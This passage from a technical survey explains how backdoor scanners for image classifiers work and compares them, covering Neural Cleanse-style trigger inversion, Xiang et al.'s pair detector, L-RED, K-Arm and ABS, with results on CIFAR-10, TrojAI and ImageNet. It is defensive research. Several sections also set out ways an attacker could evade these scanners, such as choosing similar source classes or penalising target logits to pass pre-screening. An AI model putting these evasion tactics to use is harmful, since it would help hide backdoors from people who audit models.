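Suppose also that B would have needed 40 without the backdoor. As in the scan over all classes, the hardest class in a group sets a minimum for that group's trigger:

| Group searched | Minimum size with the backdoor | Minimum size without it |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | 55 | 55 |
| F, G, H, I, J | 52 | 52 |
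| B, C | 41 | 41 |
| D, E | 55 | 55 |
| B | 12 | 40 |

The backdoor changes only the last row. If the measured sizes are close to these minimums, the algorithm also goes wrong at the first split, because F to J need a smaller trigger than the group that contains B.

Laboratories save work by pooling blood samples because one infected sample makes the whole pool test positive. In trigger inversion, however, one clean class in a group is enough to hide the infected one, so the scanner can't rule out a group without testing each class separately. For label A, a scanner that follows every branch runs nine single-class searches plus seven on larger groups, which is more work than searching the nine pairs directly.

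Tang and colleagues' recall figure describes searches over all the classes, and they did not run a divide-and-conquer scan. But the argument from the hardest class applies to any mixed group, so their conclusion is probably right for a backdoor with one source class and little leakage. Halving is more likely to work when the attacker chose many source classes, because some groups may then contain only source classes. It may also work when the trigger leaks enough to move most of a group anyway.

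### Accepting a partial flip

A scanner can also save searches by running one per label and requiring fewer pictures to change. In a ten-class model with equally large classes, each possible source class supplies one ninth of the pictures. If the scanner accepts any trigger that flips at least 11% of them, the attacker's trigger of size 12 qualifies for label A even though it works only on B. The same threshold also covers backdoors with more source classes, and the scanner still runs only $N$ searches.

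However, the lower threshold also shrinks the triggers for clean labels, which now have to work only on the easiest ninth of the pictures and not on the hardest class. The backdoor therefore stands out less. The threshold would have to be 2.4% with 43 classes and 0.1% with 1,000 classes. At 0.1%, a few borderline pictures could give a clean label a tiny trigger.

The optimisation also becomes harder to guide, because its loss averages over all the pictures and most of them come from classes on which the attacker's trigger has no effect. The search can therefore settle on a change that makes a little progress on every class and miss the one that works completely on B.

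### False alarms among many pairs

Searching more pairs also increases the chance that the outlier test flags a clean pair. If the trigger sizes of clean pairs were normally distributed, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the average. The anomaly index is on the same scale, so a threshold of 2 would flag about that share of clean pairs.

| Classes | Ordered pairs | Clean pairs flagged at a threshold of 2 | Threshold for 0.05 expected false alarms per model |
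|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 41 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | about 22,700 | 5.3 |

A clean ten-class model would thus produce about two suspicious pairs, and a clean traffic-sign model about 41. The normal distribution is only a rough guide, but it predicts 29 false alarms among the 1,282 clean labels of the face-recognition model, which is fairly close to the 23 that Neural Cleanse raised.

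Raising the threshold corrects for the number of pairs tested, but a threshold of 4 or 5 depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. Some classes are also so similar that a small change turns one into the other even in a clean model, so these natural triggers need separate tests.

The larger number of pairs has one statistical advantage. A ten-label scan has only nine clean values to compare with the smallest trigger, so the median and the MAD are unreliable. A ten-class pair search has at least 81 clean values if the attacker chose only one target class. A test designed for pairs can use them to estimate the distribution of clean values.

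### A detector built for pairs

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) developed such a test in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. Like Neural Cleanse, their detector needs only the model and some clean labelled images. To detect triggers that people can't see, it searches for a faint pattern added to the whole image instead of a patch that covers part of it.

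For source class $s$ and target class $t$, the detector looks for the smallest pattern $v$ that sends at least a share $\pi$ of the source images to the target:

$$\min_v\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big(f([x+v]_c)=t\big)\;\ge\;\pi$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images from class $s$, and $d(v)$ is the size of the pattern, measured by default with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The brackets $[\cdot]_c$ clip colour values to the allowed range, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the image's label changes to the target label and 0 otherwise.

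Gradient methods can't directly optimise the number of flipped images, because it changes in whole steps. The detector therefore starts with $v=0$ and repeatedly changes the pattern in the direction that most increases the average probability of the target label. It stops when the share of flipped images reaches $\pi$, which was 80% in the main experiments. There is no size penalty, so there is no weight to tune like the $\lambda$ in Neural Cleanse. The pattern stays fairly small because the search starts from zero and ends early. It may not be the smallest possible pattern, but the method only requires backdoored pairs to reach 80% with much smaller patterns than clean pairs do.

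The detector then takes the reciprocal of each size, $r_{st} = 1/d(v_{st})$, so that an unusually small pattern gives an unusually large value. Next, it must estimate how large these values get in clean pairs. It can't use all the pairs for this estimate, since some may belong to the backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has at most one target class, so a backdoor can affect at most $N-1$ pairs, one for each possible source. They set aside the $N-1$ largest reciprocals and use the other $(N-1)^2$ to estimate the distribution for clean pairs. With ten classes, they set aside nine values and use the other 81.

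When the model is clean, the nine largest values, which the detector sets aside, are ordinary ones from the upper end of the distribution. A curve fitted to the rest as if they were a complete sample would make large values look rarer than they are. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by fitting a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long right tail, conditioned on every value used being below the smallest one set aside. The fitted parameters then also describe the part of the tail the detector left out.

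Finally, the detector asks how likely it is that the largest of all $N(N-1)$ values would be at least as large as the observed maximum if the model were clean. If $G(r)$ is the estimated probability that a clean pair has a value of at most $r$, the answer is

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{N(N-1)}$$

The detector reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05, and it identifies the pair with the largest value. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs. With ten classes, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if the chance of a single clean pair reaching $r_{\max}$ is below about 1 in 1,750. With 43 classes, that chance must be below about 1 in 35,000.

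The formula treats the pairs as independent, but a label that is easy to reach from one class is often easy to reach from others. This dependence would make the test too cautious. If the Gamma curve fits poorly in its tail, the test could be too cautious or too quick to raise an alarm.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, in four groups of 25. One group was clean, and another had a backdoor whose trigger changed one colour value in each of four pixels. The last two groups used a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, with one source class in one group and all nine non-target classes in the other. The single source class was always "automobile". All three kinds of backdoor worked at least 97% of the time on average. The detectors had 100 clean images per class.

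The table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected and the share of clean models it passed. The Neural Cleanse rows use the paper's own version of the per-label search, with a fixed $\lambda$ and a required flip share of 80% unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
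| Pair detector, L2 size | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Pair detector, L1 size | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 size | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 size | 56% | 64% | 100% | 72% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 size, 50% flips | 36% | 16% | 88% | 96% |

The two chessboard columns give the fairest comparison for Neural Cleanse because they use the same trigger and nearly the same number of poisoned images, 1,000 for one source class and 900 for nine. Neural Cleanse found all 25 backdoors with nine source classes but only four with one. It was not designed for such faint patterns, but that can't explain the difference, because it detected the same pattern when the backdoor worked on every class.

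The last row shows a small test of accepting partial flips, with the required share lowered from 80% to 50%. The scan found no more single-source backdoors and missed some of the universal ones, but it raised fewer false alarms. The test doesn't settle whether accepting partial flips helps, because a trigger that works on only one class in ten would need a threshold of about 11%.

The pair detector got credit only for naming both a correct source and the correct target, while Neural Cleanse only had to name the target. The pair detector named the correct target for every single-source chessboard backdoor. When it named the wrong source, the backdoor also worked on more than 88% of images from that class.

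Xiang and colleagues found that many triggers also worked on classes the attacker had not chosen, which they call collateral damage. They attribute this leakage to resemblance between classes, whereas Tang and colleagues think the model learns a simple rule that the trigger alone means the target label. Both may contribute. The leakage justifies leaving $N-1$ values out of the fit instead of one. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the clean distribution to all 90 values, detection dropped to between 44% and 52%, because the backdoored pairs made large values look normal.

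The detector was less sensitive to its other settings. It found at least 80% of the four-pixel backdoors for every flip share between 40% and 90%. It also found more than 80% with ten clean images per class, and its results levelled off above 25.

A stronger trigger did not help the attacker either. In another 25 models, Xiang and colleagues raised the size of the chessboard from 0.2 to 1.2, about the size needed for a clean pair. The detector still caught every model, because it found a weaker chessboard of size 0.10 that worked as well. The search can therefore find a small trigger even when the attacker used a large one, although this experiment covers only one type of pattern.

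None of these attacks used cover samples, which Xiang and colleagues mention as a future way to make an attack more "surgical". The bound on the trigger size doesn't depend on leakage, so the pair search should also find a backdoor that works on only one class. But TaCT may need a stronger trigger on the source class, and these experiments don't measure that.

### Which triggers the pair search can find

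A search over the right pair of classes can still miss a backdoor if it tests the wrong kind of change. The basic detector adds the same small values to every picture, whereas a sticker replaces part of the picture. Xiang and colleagues report that the detector failed on backdoors triggered by a replaced patch.

They got around this by adding the pattern to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the image. This version detected patches and a chessboard that multiplied colour values by 1.02. It also found 88% of the four-pixel backdoors and all of the chessboard ones without flagging any of the 25 clean models.

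Triggers that are large visible objects need a different method, because they may be bigger than the change that turns one clean class into another. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review by the same three researchers, describes a version that still searches every pair. This version fixes the area that the trigger may cover, for example a square five, six or seven pixels wide, and finds the largest share of source images that a pattern of that size can flip to the target class. A defender who wants to cover both invisible and visible triggers must therefore run two searches for every pair.

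Similar classes remain a problem. If a model already mistakes some images of one class for another, a small pattern is enough to raise the share misclassified to 80%. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a pattern would be needed to produce those initial mistakes and adding that to the measured size. They acknowledge that the correction can't help when two classes are close together but rarely confused.

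### Does the pair search really cost more?

On CIFAR-10, the pair detector took 698 seconds on average for the four-pixel models, and Neural Cleanse took 912. Xiang and colleagues also argue that the two methods have the same theoretical cost, which seems to contradict the extra factor of $N$ in the Neural Cleanse paper.

Suppose the defender has $n$ clean images per class. A per-label method runs $N$ searches, and each step of a search processes $(N-1)n$ images. A pair method runs $N(N-1)$ searches, but each step processes only $n$ images. Running one step of every search therefore processes $N(N-1)n$ images with either method. The factor of $N$ appears only if each search processes the same number of images, as the estimate of 278 days assumes.

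Comparing the two searches at equal numbers of images per class is unfair when there are many classes. With 1,283 classes, one image per class already gives a per-label search 1,282 images, which may be enough. Judging by the CIFAR-10 results, the pair search would need at least ten images per class to work well, so it would process at least ten times as many in total. The gap would be even larger if the per-label search needed only a few hundred images altogether.

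Xiang, Miller and Kesidis later made the same point about their earlier detector in *L-RED* (2020). They estimated that the earlier detector would take several days on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 9,900 pairs. Their new method took less than three hours with one image per class.

### Learning which classes are the sources

L-RED runs one search per target label but lets the search decide which source classes matter. It gives each possible source class $s$ a weight $w_s$, with the weights adding up to 1. If $q_s$ is the share of images from class $s$ that the current pattern flips, the search continues until the weighted average is high enough:

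$$Q_t = \sum_{s\ne t} w_s\, q_s \;\ge\; \pi$$

All the weights start out equal. After each small change to the pattern, the method gives more weight to the classes that flip most easily:

$$w_s \propto \exp(q_s/T), \qquad T = -\log Q_t$$

$T$ is large while few images flip, which keeps the weights nearly equal. As more images flip, $T$ falls and the weight can concentrate on a few classes. The search does not pick the leading class immediately, although that would take less computation, because an early lead may be due to chance and the search would then be limited to a clean pair.

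This accepts partial flips more carefully. A pattern that flips 90% of one class can satisfy the condition if that class has nearly all the weight, but one that flips only a few borderline images across many classes can't.

Xiang and colleagues compared L-RED with their pair detector and with a search that treats every class as a source. They used 60 backdoored and 10 clean CIFAR-10 models, with eight images per class unless stated otherwise.

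| Method | One source | Three sources | Nine sources | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair search | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| All classes as sources | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| L-RED | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| L-RED, two images per class | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

L-RED took about as long as the pair search when it used eight images per class. Using two images per class cut the average time from around eight or nine minutes to two or three.

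Here the pair search found only two of ten single-source backdoors that changed four pixels, whereas in the earlier 2019 paper ten images per class had been enough to find more than 80% of a similar kind. The network, the exact trigger and the required share of flipped images all differed, so the drop can't be due to the number of images alone. Still, a pair search can fail when the defender has only a few images of each class, even though it examines the right pair.

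L-RED's perfect score may depend partly on leakage, because the attacks it was tested on also used ordinary poisoning without cover samples. Suppose a pattern flips every image from one source class and none from the other eight. If all classes start with equal weights, repeated updates by the formula above raise the source's weight from 11% to about 18%, where it stops. The weighted average flip rate is then also 18%, far below the required 90%, so the pattern has to keep growing until other classes flip as well. By this calculation, L-RED could miss a backdoor that stays within its source class, much as Neural Cleanse does, while a search of that one source-target pair could still find a small trigger.

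## K-Arm: sharing search time among class pairs

Searching each class pair separately avoids L-RED's possible reliance on leakage, but it takes too long when a model has many classes. K-Arm, the scanner introduced in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), still searches pairs separately, but it works briefly on every pair and then spends most of the remaining time on the pairs that look most promising.

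K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in the study of decisions in which a gambler has limited coins and a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. If he plays only the machine that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one, but if he plays them all equally, he wastes coins on bad ones.

In K-Arm, each arm is one trigger inversion. A model with $N$ classes has $N$ arms for universal backdoors, one per target label, and $N(N-1)$ arms for source-specific backdoors, one per ordered pair:

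$$K = N + N(N-1) = N^2$$

A model with 23 classes therefore has 529 arms. Each arm uses the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, which *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes as the basis of most trigger inversion methods.

### Why an early ranking misleads

Wang and colleagues saved time on the face-recognition model by running every search for about ten steps, then finishing only those with the smallest triggers. Shen and colleagues call this shortcut pre-selection. It relies on the ranking of labels by trigger size settling early.

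The ranking was less stable on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One of these models had 14 labels and a universal backdoor, and the scanner could finish only five searches within the time limit. After ten steps, the target label's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so pre-selection dropped that label. In another model, the target label's trigger stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, when it fell below them.

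Shen and colleagues tracked 100 backdoored models from each of the competition's first four rounds. After a short first phase, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. This share levelled off at about 90% after many more rounds of K-Arm. Pre-selection can keep more than one candidate, but if it drops the right one, further searching cannot recover it.

Extending the first phase for every arm isn't an efficient solution. Twenty rounds would mean hundreds of passes over the images for each arm, and the four sets of models levelled off at different points.

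### How K-Arm divides the rounds

A round in K-Arm ends when the optimiser finds a trigger that is smaller than the arm's previous one and still sends at least 99% of the images to the target label. If ten passes over the images produce no such trigger, the round fails.

K-Arm first gives every arm two warm-up rounds. It then assigns one round at a time by a rule called epsilon-greedy. With probability $\epsilon = 0.3$, it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score. The random picks give an arm that started badly a chance to recover.

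The score rewards arms whose triggers have shrunk quickly and arms whose triggers are already small. For arm $l$, let $|M_1(l)|$ be the size of the first working trigger, $|M(l)|$ the current size, and $t_l$ the time spent on the arm so far. Then

$$A(l) = \frac{|M_1(l)| - |M(l)|}{t_l} + \frac{\beta}{|M(l)|}, \qquad \beta = 10^5$$

In the paper's printed formula, the two sizes in the first term are in the opposite order, so the term is negative whenever a trigger shrinks. Taken literally, that formula would favour arms that make little progress. The version above follows the paper's text, in which K-Arm favours arms whose triggers keep shrinking.

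Early in the scan, triggers are large and shrink quickly, so the first term matters more. Later, progress slows even for the true target, and the second term directs the remaining rounds to the smallest triggers. The scan stops when it finds a sufficiently small trigger or runs out of time. Scanning a clean model should therefore take the full time limit.

### Seven rounds of an invented scan

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor that turns stop signs into "80 limit". To keep the example short, only four arms are in play, and each round takes one unit of time. After the two warm-up rounds they stand as follows:

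| Arm | First size | Current size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop → 80 limit (backdoor) | 4,000 | 3,600 | 228 |
| yield → roundabout | 2,400 | 1,900 | 303 |
| no entry → parking | 3,000 | 2,800 | 136 |
| any sign → crossing | 5,000 | 4,800 | 121 |

The backdoor's score is (4,000 − 3,600) / 2 + 100,000 / 3,600, or about 228. If pre-selection kept the two smallest triggers, it would now drop the backdoor for good. K-Arm might continue like this:

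| Round | Arm | Reason | Change in size | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yield → roundabout | highest score | 1,900 to 1,850 | 237 |
| 2 | yield → roundabout | highest score | none, round fails | 192 |
| 3 | stop → 80 limit | highest score | 3,600 to 2,600 | 505 |
| 4 | no entry → parking | random choice | 2,800 to 2,750 | 120 |
| 5 | stop → 80 limit | highest score | 2,600 to 1,400 | 721 |
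| 6 | stop → 80 limit | highest score | 1,400 to 600 | 847 |
| 7 | stop → 80 limit | highest score | 600 to 250 | 1,025 |

The yield sign's arm has the highest score at first, but its score falls because the time spent on it grows while its trigger hardly shrinks. After two rounds, the backdoor's arm has the highest score. With the formula as printed, the first greedy choice would have been "no entry → parking". The triggers for that arm and "any sign → crossing" have shrunk the least, so the first terms of their scores are the least negative, and "no entry → parking" has the smaller trigger of the two.

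### A fixed limit on trigger size

K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest trigger it finds is below a fixed size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for the ImageNet models. The invented scan ends at 250, so K-Arm would report a backdoor. Images in the first TrojAI round measure 224×224 pixels, so an opaque 300-pixel patch would cover 0.6% of an image.

Because K-Arm doesn't compare labels with each other, an attacker can't hide a backdoor by infecting most labels. It also gives a usable result for a model with two classes, where Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is always 0.67.

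The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the limit. Shen and colleagues tested different limits on 40 models from the second TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. Limits between 300 and 500 classified about 91% of these models correctly, while lower ones missed many real triggers. Someone who buys a single model of an unfamiliar kind has no such collection for calibrating the limit. The right value also depends on the images and the task, since Wang and colleagues found that clean labels are much easier to reach in some models than in others.

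### Shortening the list with clean images

Even two rounds per arm take a long time when there are $N^2$ arms. Shen and colleagues estimate the expected time until K-Arm has finished the trigger for the true target. If this takes $R$ rounds of equal length $t$, and the score picks the right arm with probability $p$, the estimate is

$$E[T] = 2Kt + \frac{(R-2)\,t}{(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon/K}$$

The first term is the warm-up. The denominator of the second term is the probability that the right arm is chosen in any given round. An exhaustive scan that runs each arm to completion in turn takes $(K+1)Rt/2$ on average to finish the right one.

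For the model with 529 arms, if $R = 50$ and $p = 0.5$, the exhaustive scan takes 13,250 rounds and K-Arm takes about 1,195, of which 1,058 are warm-up. With only 20 arms, K-Arm would need about 172 rounds. These estimates are rough because they treat $p$ as constant, although the right arm often scores poorly at first and well later. Still, they show that with many classes, most of the remaining savings have to come from a shorter list of arms.

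Before the warm-up, K-Arm shortens the list by running the clean images through the model and ranking the logits, the model's raw scores for each label. For a source-specific backdoor, the arm from class $s$ to class $t$ stays on the list only if the logit of $t$ ranks in the top 25% of logits on at least 90% of the images of class $s$. For a universal backdoor, the target label's logit must rank in the top 25% on at least 65% of all the clean images.

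This pre-screening can work because a poisoned image still contains features of its true class. A stop sign with the attacker's sticker looks like a stop sign, even though it is labeled "80 limit". Training on many such images can teach the network to associate stop signs with "80 limit", which raises that label's logit on clean stop signs too. The clean stop signs in the training set keep "stop" in first place, but "80 limit" may rank higher than it otherwise would.

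On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, pre-screening reduced the 1,000 universal arms to 20. The logits were sometimes enough to find the target without trigger inversion. Shen and colleagues tested clean models alongside four CIFAR-10 models and four traffic-sign models whose triggers changed from image to image. When they raised the pre-screening requirement from 65% to 70% of the images, pre-screening alone identified every backdoored model with no false alarms.

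However, pre-screening has the same weakness as pre-selection, because an arm it removes never returns. For one model from the fourth TrojAI round, pre-screening cut 342 pairs to 13 and removed the backdoored pair, since its target label was in the top 25% on only 60% of the source images. K-Arm then passed the model as clean.

The rule is especially strict when the defender has few images. The fourth-round models came with only two to five images per class, so the rule removes a pair if the target label ranks too low on just one of them.

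### Checking the reverse direction

A clean model can also have a small natural trigger between two classes, so finding a small trigger doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Shen and colleagues found a natural trigger in a clean fourth-round model with two similar signs, classes 4 and 20. The inverted trigger resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS reported the model as backdoored.

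Natural triggers tend to work in both directions. If a small change turns a "30 limit" sign into a "50 limit" sign, another small change will probably turn it back. A backdoor usually works in one direction only, because the attacker has trained the model to turn stop signs into "80 limit" but has done nothing to help the reverse. For class pairs, K-Arm therefore divides the score of one direction by the score of the other:

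$$A_{\text{sym}}(s,t) = \frac{A(s\to t)}{A(t\to s)}$$

Add the pair "30 limit → 50 limit" to the invented scan and look at both pairs after warm-up:

| Pair | Forward sizes | Forward score | Reverse sizes | Reverse score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop → 80 limit | 4,000 to 3,600 | 228 | 4,200 to 4,100 | 74 | 3.1 |
| 30 limit → 50 limit | 900 to 500 | 400 | 950 to 520 | 407 | 1.0 |

The ordinary score would rank the pair of speed limits first from the start, and a few more rounds might shrink its trigger below 300 and cause a false alarm. The ratio ranks the backdoor well ahead of that pair.

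As the paper describes it, the check only affects which pairs get rounds, and the final decision still depends on trigger size alone. The check therefore prevents a false alarm only if a natural trigger gets too few rounds to shrink below the size limit, and random selection can still give it some rounds.

The check can also steer the search away from a real backdoor. In one second-round model, the attacker's source and target signs differed only in the central symbol. The triggers in the two directions shrank at the same pace, so the ratio stayed close to 1 and K-Arm rarely chose the pair. It used most of its rounds on another pair, found no trigger below 300 and judged the model clean.

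An attacker could exploit this by picking a source class that resembles the target. With traffic signs, that choice might not make the attack any less harmful, since reading a 30 limit as an 80 limit is dangerous. Planting a second backdoor in the opposite direction should also bring the ratio closer to 1. Shen and colleagues didn't test either strategy.

### ABS: looking for a compromised neuron

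In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) avoid searching every label or pair by examining the network's neurons first. The name is short for artificial brain stimulation, after the medical technique of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response. The scanner assumes that training a backdoor leaves at least one compromised neuron, which can push the model towards the target label on its own when activated at a certain level.

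ABS runs a clean image through the model, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in the same layer fixed, and records how the score of every label changes. Calculating this response exactly could take time exponential in the number of layers, so ABS samples activation levels and adds more samples wherever the response isn't close to a straight line.

It repeats this for every neuron, using at least one image per label. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise in the label's score across the images. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these values across labels. A neuron that responds to an ordinary feature should rank low, because it may raise several labels at once or raise a label on only some images.

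For the top ten neurons, ABS inverts a trigger that raises the chosen neuron's activation, changes the other neurons in the layer as little as possible and covers a small area. It then tests whether the trigger sends other clean images to a single label. The paper tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In most tests, the triggers for backdoored models flipped at least 90% of the images, and the lowest figure was 77%. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, a trigger that looked like deer antlers flipped 80% of the images, so ABS also picks up natural triggers.

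Source-specific backdoors break ABS's assumption that the trigger works on images of any class. If stimulating the compromised neuron raises the target label only on images of the source class, the smallest rise across all images will be low, and the neuron may not rank in the top ten. Detecting these backdoors was not Liu and colleagues' main goal. They thought ABS would probably still detect them, but would need more images and raise more false alarms. In Tang and colleagues' tests with TaCT, ABS raised far too many false alarms to be useful.

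ABS also pre-selects, because it tries to invert triggers for only the ten highest-ranked neurons. In one first-round TrojAI model, the compromised neuron ranked 134th, so ABS never tried to invert its trigger.

### Results on the TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 models from the competition's training sets. The first round had only universal backdoors, in models with five classes. The second and third rounds had both universal and source-specific backdoors, in models with 5 to 25 classes. The fourth had only source-specific backdoors, in models with 15 to 44 classes. The comparison covers polygon-shaped patch triggers but not triggers that apply a photo filter.

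Each cell gives the accuracy, meaning the share of models classified correctly as backdoored or clean, and the average time per model:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Pre-selection | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
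| K-Arm | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | not run | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 110 s |
| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry | not run | 89%, 340 s | 91%, 290 s | 89%, 204 s |

Pre-screening made K-Arm 10 to 15 times faster and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The symmetry check then roughly doubled the time, and accuracy rose by 14 points in round 2, 12 in round 3 and 9 in round 4. The paper's table gives no accuracy for Neural Cleanse after round 1, but the text includes an average of 57% for the later rounds.

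These accuracies overstate how well the methods detect backdoors. Removing the filter triggers took out only backdoored models, and by the paper's counts about 70% of the remaining models in rounds 2 to 4 were clean. A scanner that labeled every model clean would be right about 70% of the time. Pre-selection did worse than that, and K-Arm without the symmetry check did only 5 to 12 points better.

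AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing yields 0.5, and the measure doesn't depend on how many models are clean. K-Arm with both additions had AUCs of 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89 in rounds 2 to 4. Without symmetry, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.81, while that of ABS was between 0.55 and 0.57. ABS's 79% accuracy in round 4 therefore seems to reflect mainly the large number of clean models. Its poor scores are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with ABS, because Yingqi Liu is first author of the ABS paper and joint first author of the K-Arm paper.

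K-Arm also did much better than Neural Cleanse in round 1, where both scanners could finish and no pair search was necessary. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive scan keeps shrinking the triggers of clean labels until some become as small as a real one. K-Arm spends less time on those labels. If that is right, K-Arm's results depend partly on the time budget, and a longer scan could raise more false alarms. The outlier test may also have hurt Neural Cleanse's results, since with five labels it has very few values to compare.

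The competition also tested submissions on models whose status only the organisers knew, and these tests included filter triggers. The K-Arm paper describes such triggers as out of scope and does not explain how the K-Arm submission handled them.

| Hidden test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm's rank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| K-Arm's AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
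| ABS's AUC | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| K-Arm's seconds per model | 290 | 290 | 232 | 201 |

Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round. The organisers ranked entries by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and asked for a loss below 0.348. K-Arm met that target in three of the four rounds and just missed it in round 2 with a loss of 0.35, although Shen and colleagues claim in their introduction that it met the target in all four. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison on the training sets, because they couldn't adjust their settings to models whose answers they didn't have.

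### A thousand classes

ImageNet is a harder test of speed because it has 1,000 classes. Shen and colleagues used six models with source-specific backdoors from the existing hidden-trigger attack, along with seven clean models. In a separate test, they used seven models with universal backdoors and seven clean ones.

| Method | Source-specific: accuracy | Time per model | Universal: accuracy | Time per model |
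|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | no result | about two weeks | 71% | 61 hours |
| Pre-selection | 54% | 48 hours | 64% | 12 hours |
| ABS | 100% | 108 hours | 100% | 1.4 hours |
| K-Arm | 85% | 24 hours | 88% | 5.3 hours |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | 85% | 33 minutes | 100% | 4 minutes |
| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry | 100% | 67 minutes | not run | not run |

On the source-specific backdoors, K-Arm with both additions matched ABS's perfect score in about one hundredth of the time. Pre-selection classified seven of the 13 models correctly, the same number it would have got right by calling them all clean. The symmetry check corrected only two models, too few to measure its value, but the much larger TrojAI sets show a similar benefit.

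ABS's perfect score here doesn't fit well with its failure against TaCT or its low AUC on TrojAI. The attack was different, though, and six backdoored models are a small sample. Shen and colleagues didn't test TaCT, so the comparison doesn't show how K-Arm would perform against it.

K-Arm's 24-hour run without pre-screening is also puzzling. Two warm-up rounds for each of the one million arms would leave at most about 0.04 seconds per round. Finding a trigger that flips 99% of the images that quickly seems implausible, so this run may have covered only some of the pairs. The 67-minute run doesn't have this problem because pre-screening had shortened the list.

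### Backdoors that K-Arm misses

In about 10% of the TrojAI models that Shen and colleagues followed, the true target never ranked first, no matter how many rounds the scan ran. In one of these failures, pre-screening had removed the correct pair, and in another, the symmetry check had held it back. K-Arm also inherits Neural Cleanse's bias toward small triggers. Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers, such as photo filters and those that combine features of several classes. A scan with a fixed size limit of 300 would miss these even if it spent plenty of time on their arms.

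K-Arm's results on other attacks have been weaker. *Complex Backdoor Detection* (2022) reports an accuracy of 55% to 58% for K-Arm alone and 73% to 75% with EX-RAY, a method that works on top of another scanner.

An attacker who knows about the pre-screening can also try to keep the target label's logit low on clean images of the source class. Shen and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty on that logit during training. They used ten models and several strengths:

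| Penalty strength | Model accuracy | Attack success rate | Right arm kept | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 92.6% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 35.4% | 0.0% | no backdoor | no backdoor |

At a strength of 100, K-Arm detected only 40% of the backdoors, but the model's accuracy also fell by 14.5 points. A buyer who checks accuracy might reject such a model before scanning it. The attack requires control over training, so someone who can only contribute poisoned images couldn't use it in this form.

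This penalty may lower the model's accuracy more than necessary. It pushes the logit down on every source image, but the filter drops the pair once the target label falls out of the top 25% on more than a tenth of them. A penalty aimed at the label's rank on a few images might hide the backdoor with less loss of accuracy. Shen and colleagues did not test this penalty or any attack on the scheduler or the trigger inversion, and they left such attacks to future work.

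## Scoring class pairs by more than trigger size

K-Arm reports a backdoor when it finds a small enough trigger, but a natural trigger between two similar classes can be just as small. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A 25×25 patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch works because the model has learnt what a junco's head looks like.

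Liu and colleagues also list the size of the inverted trigger for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes in a backdoored model and a clean one. The trigger for the attacker's pair (automobile to airplane) had size 21 in the backdoored model, while the trigger from cat to dog had size 24 in the clean model. A limit of 22 or 23 would separate these two models, but nobody could have known that in advance.

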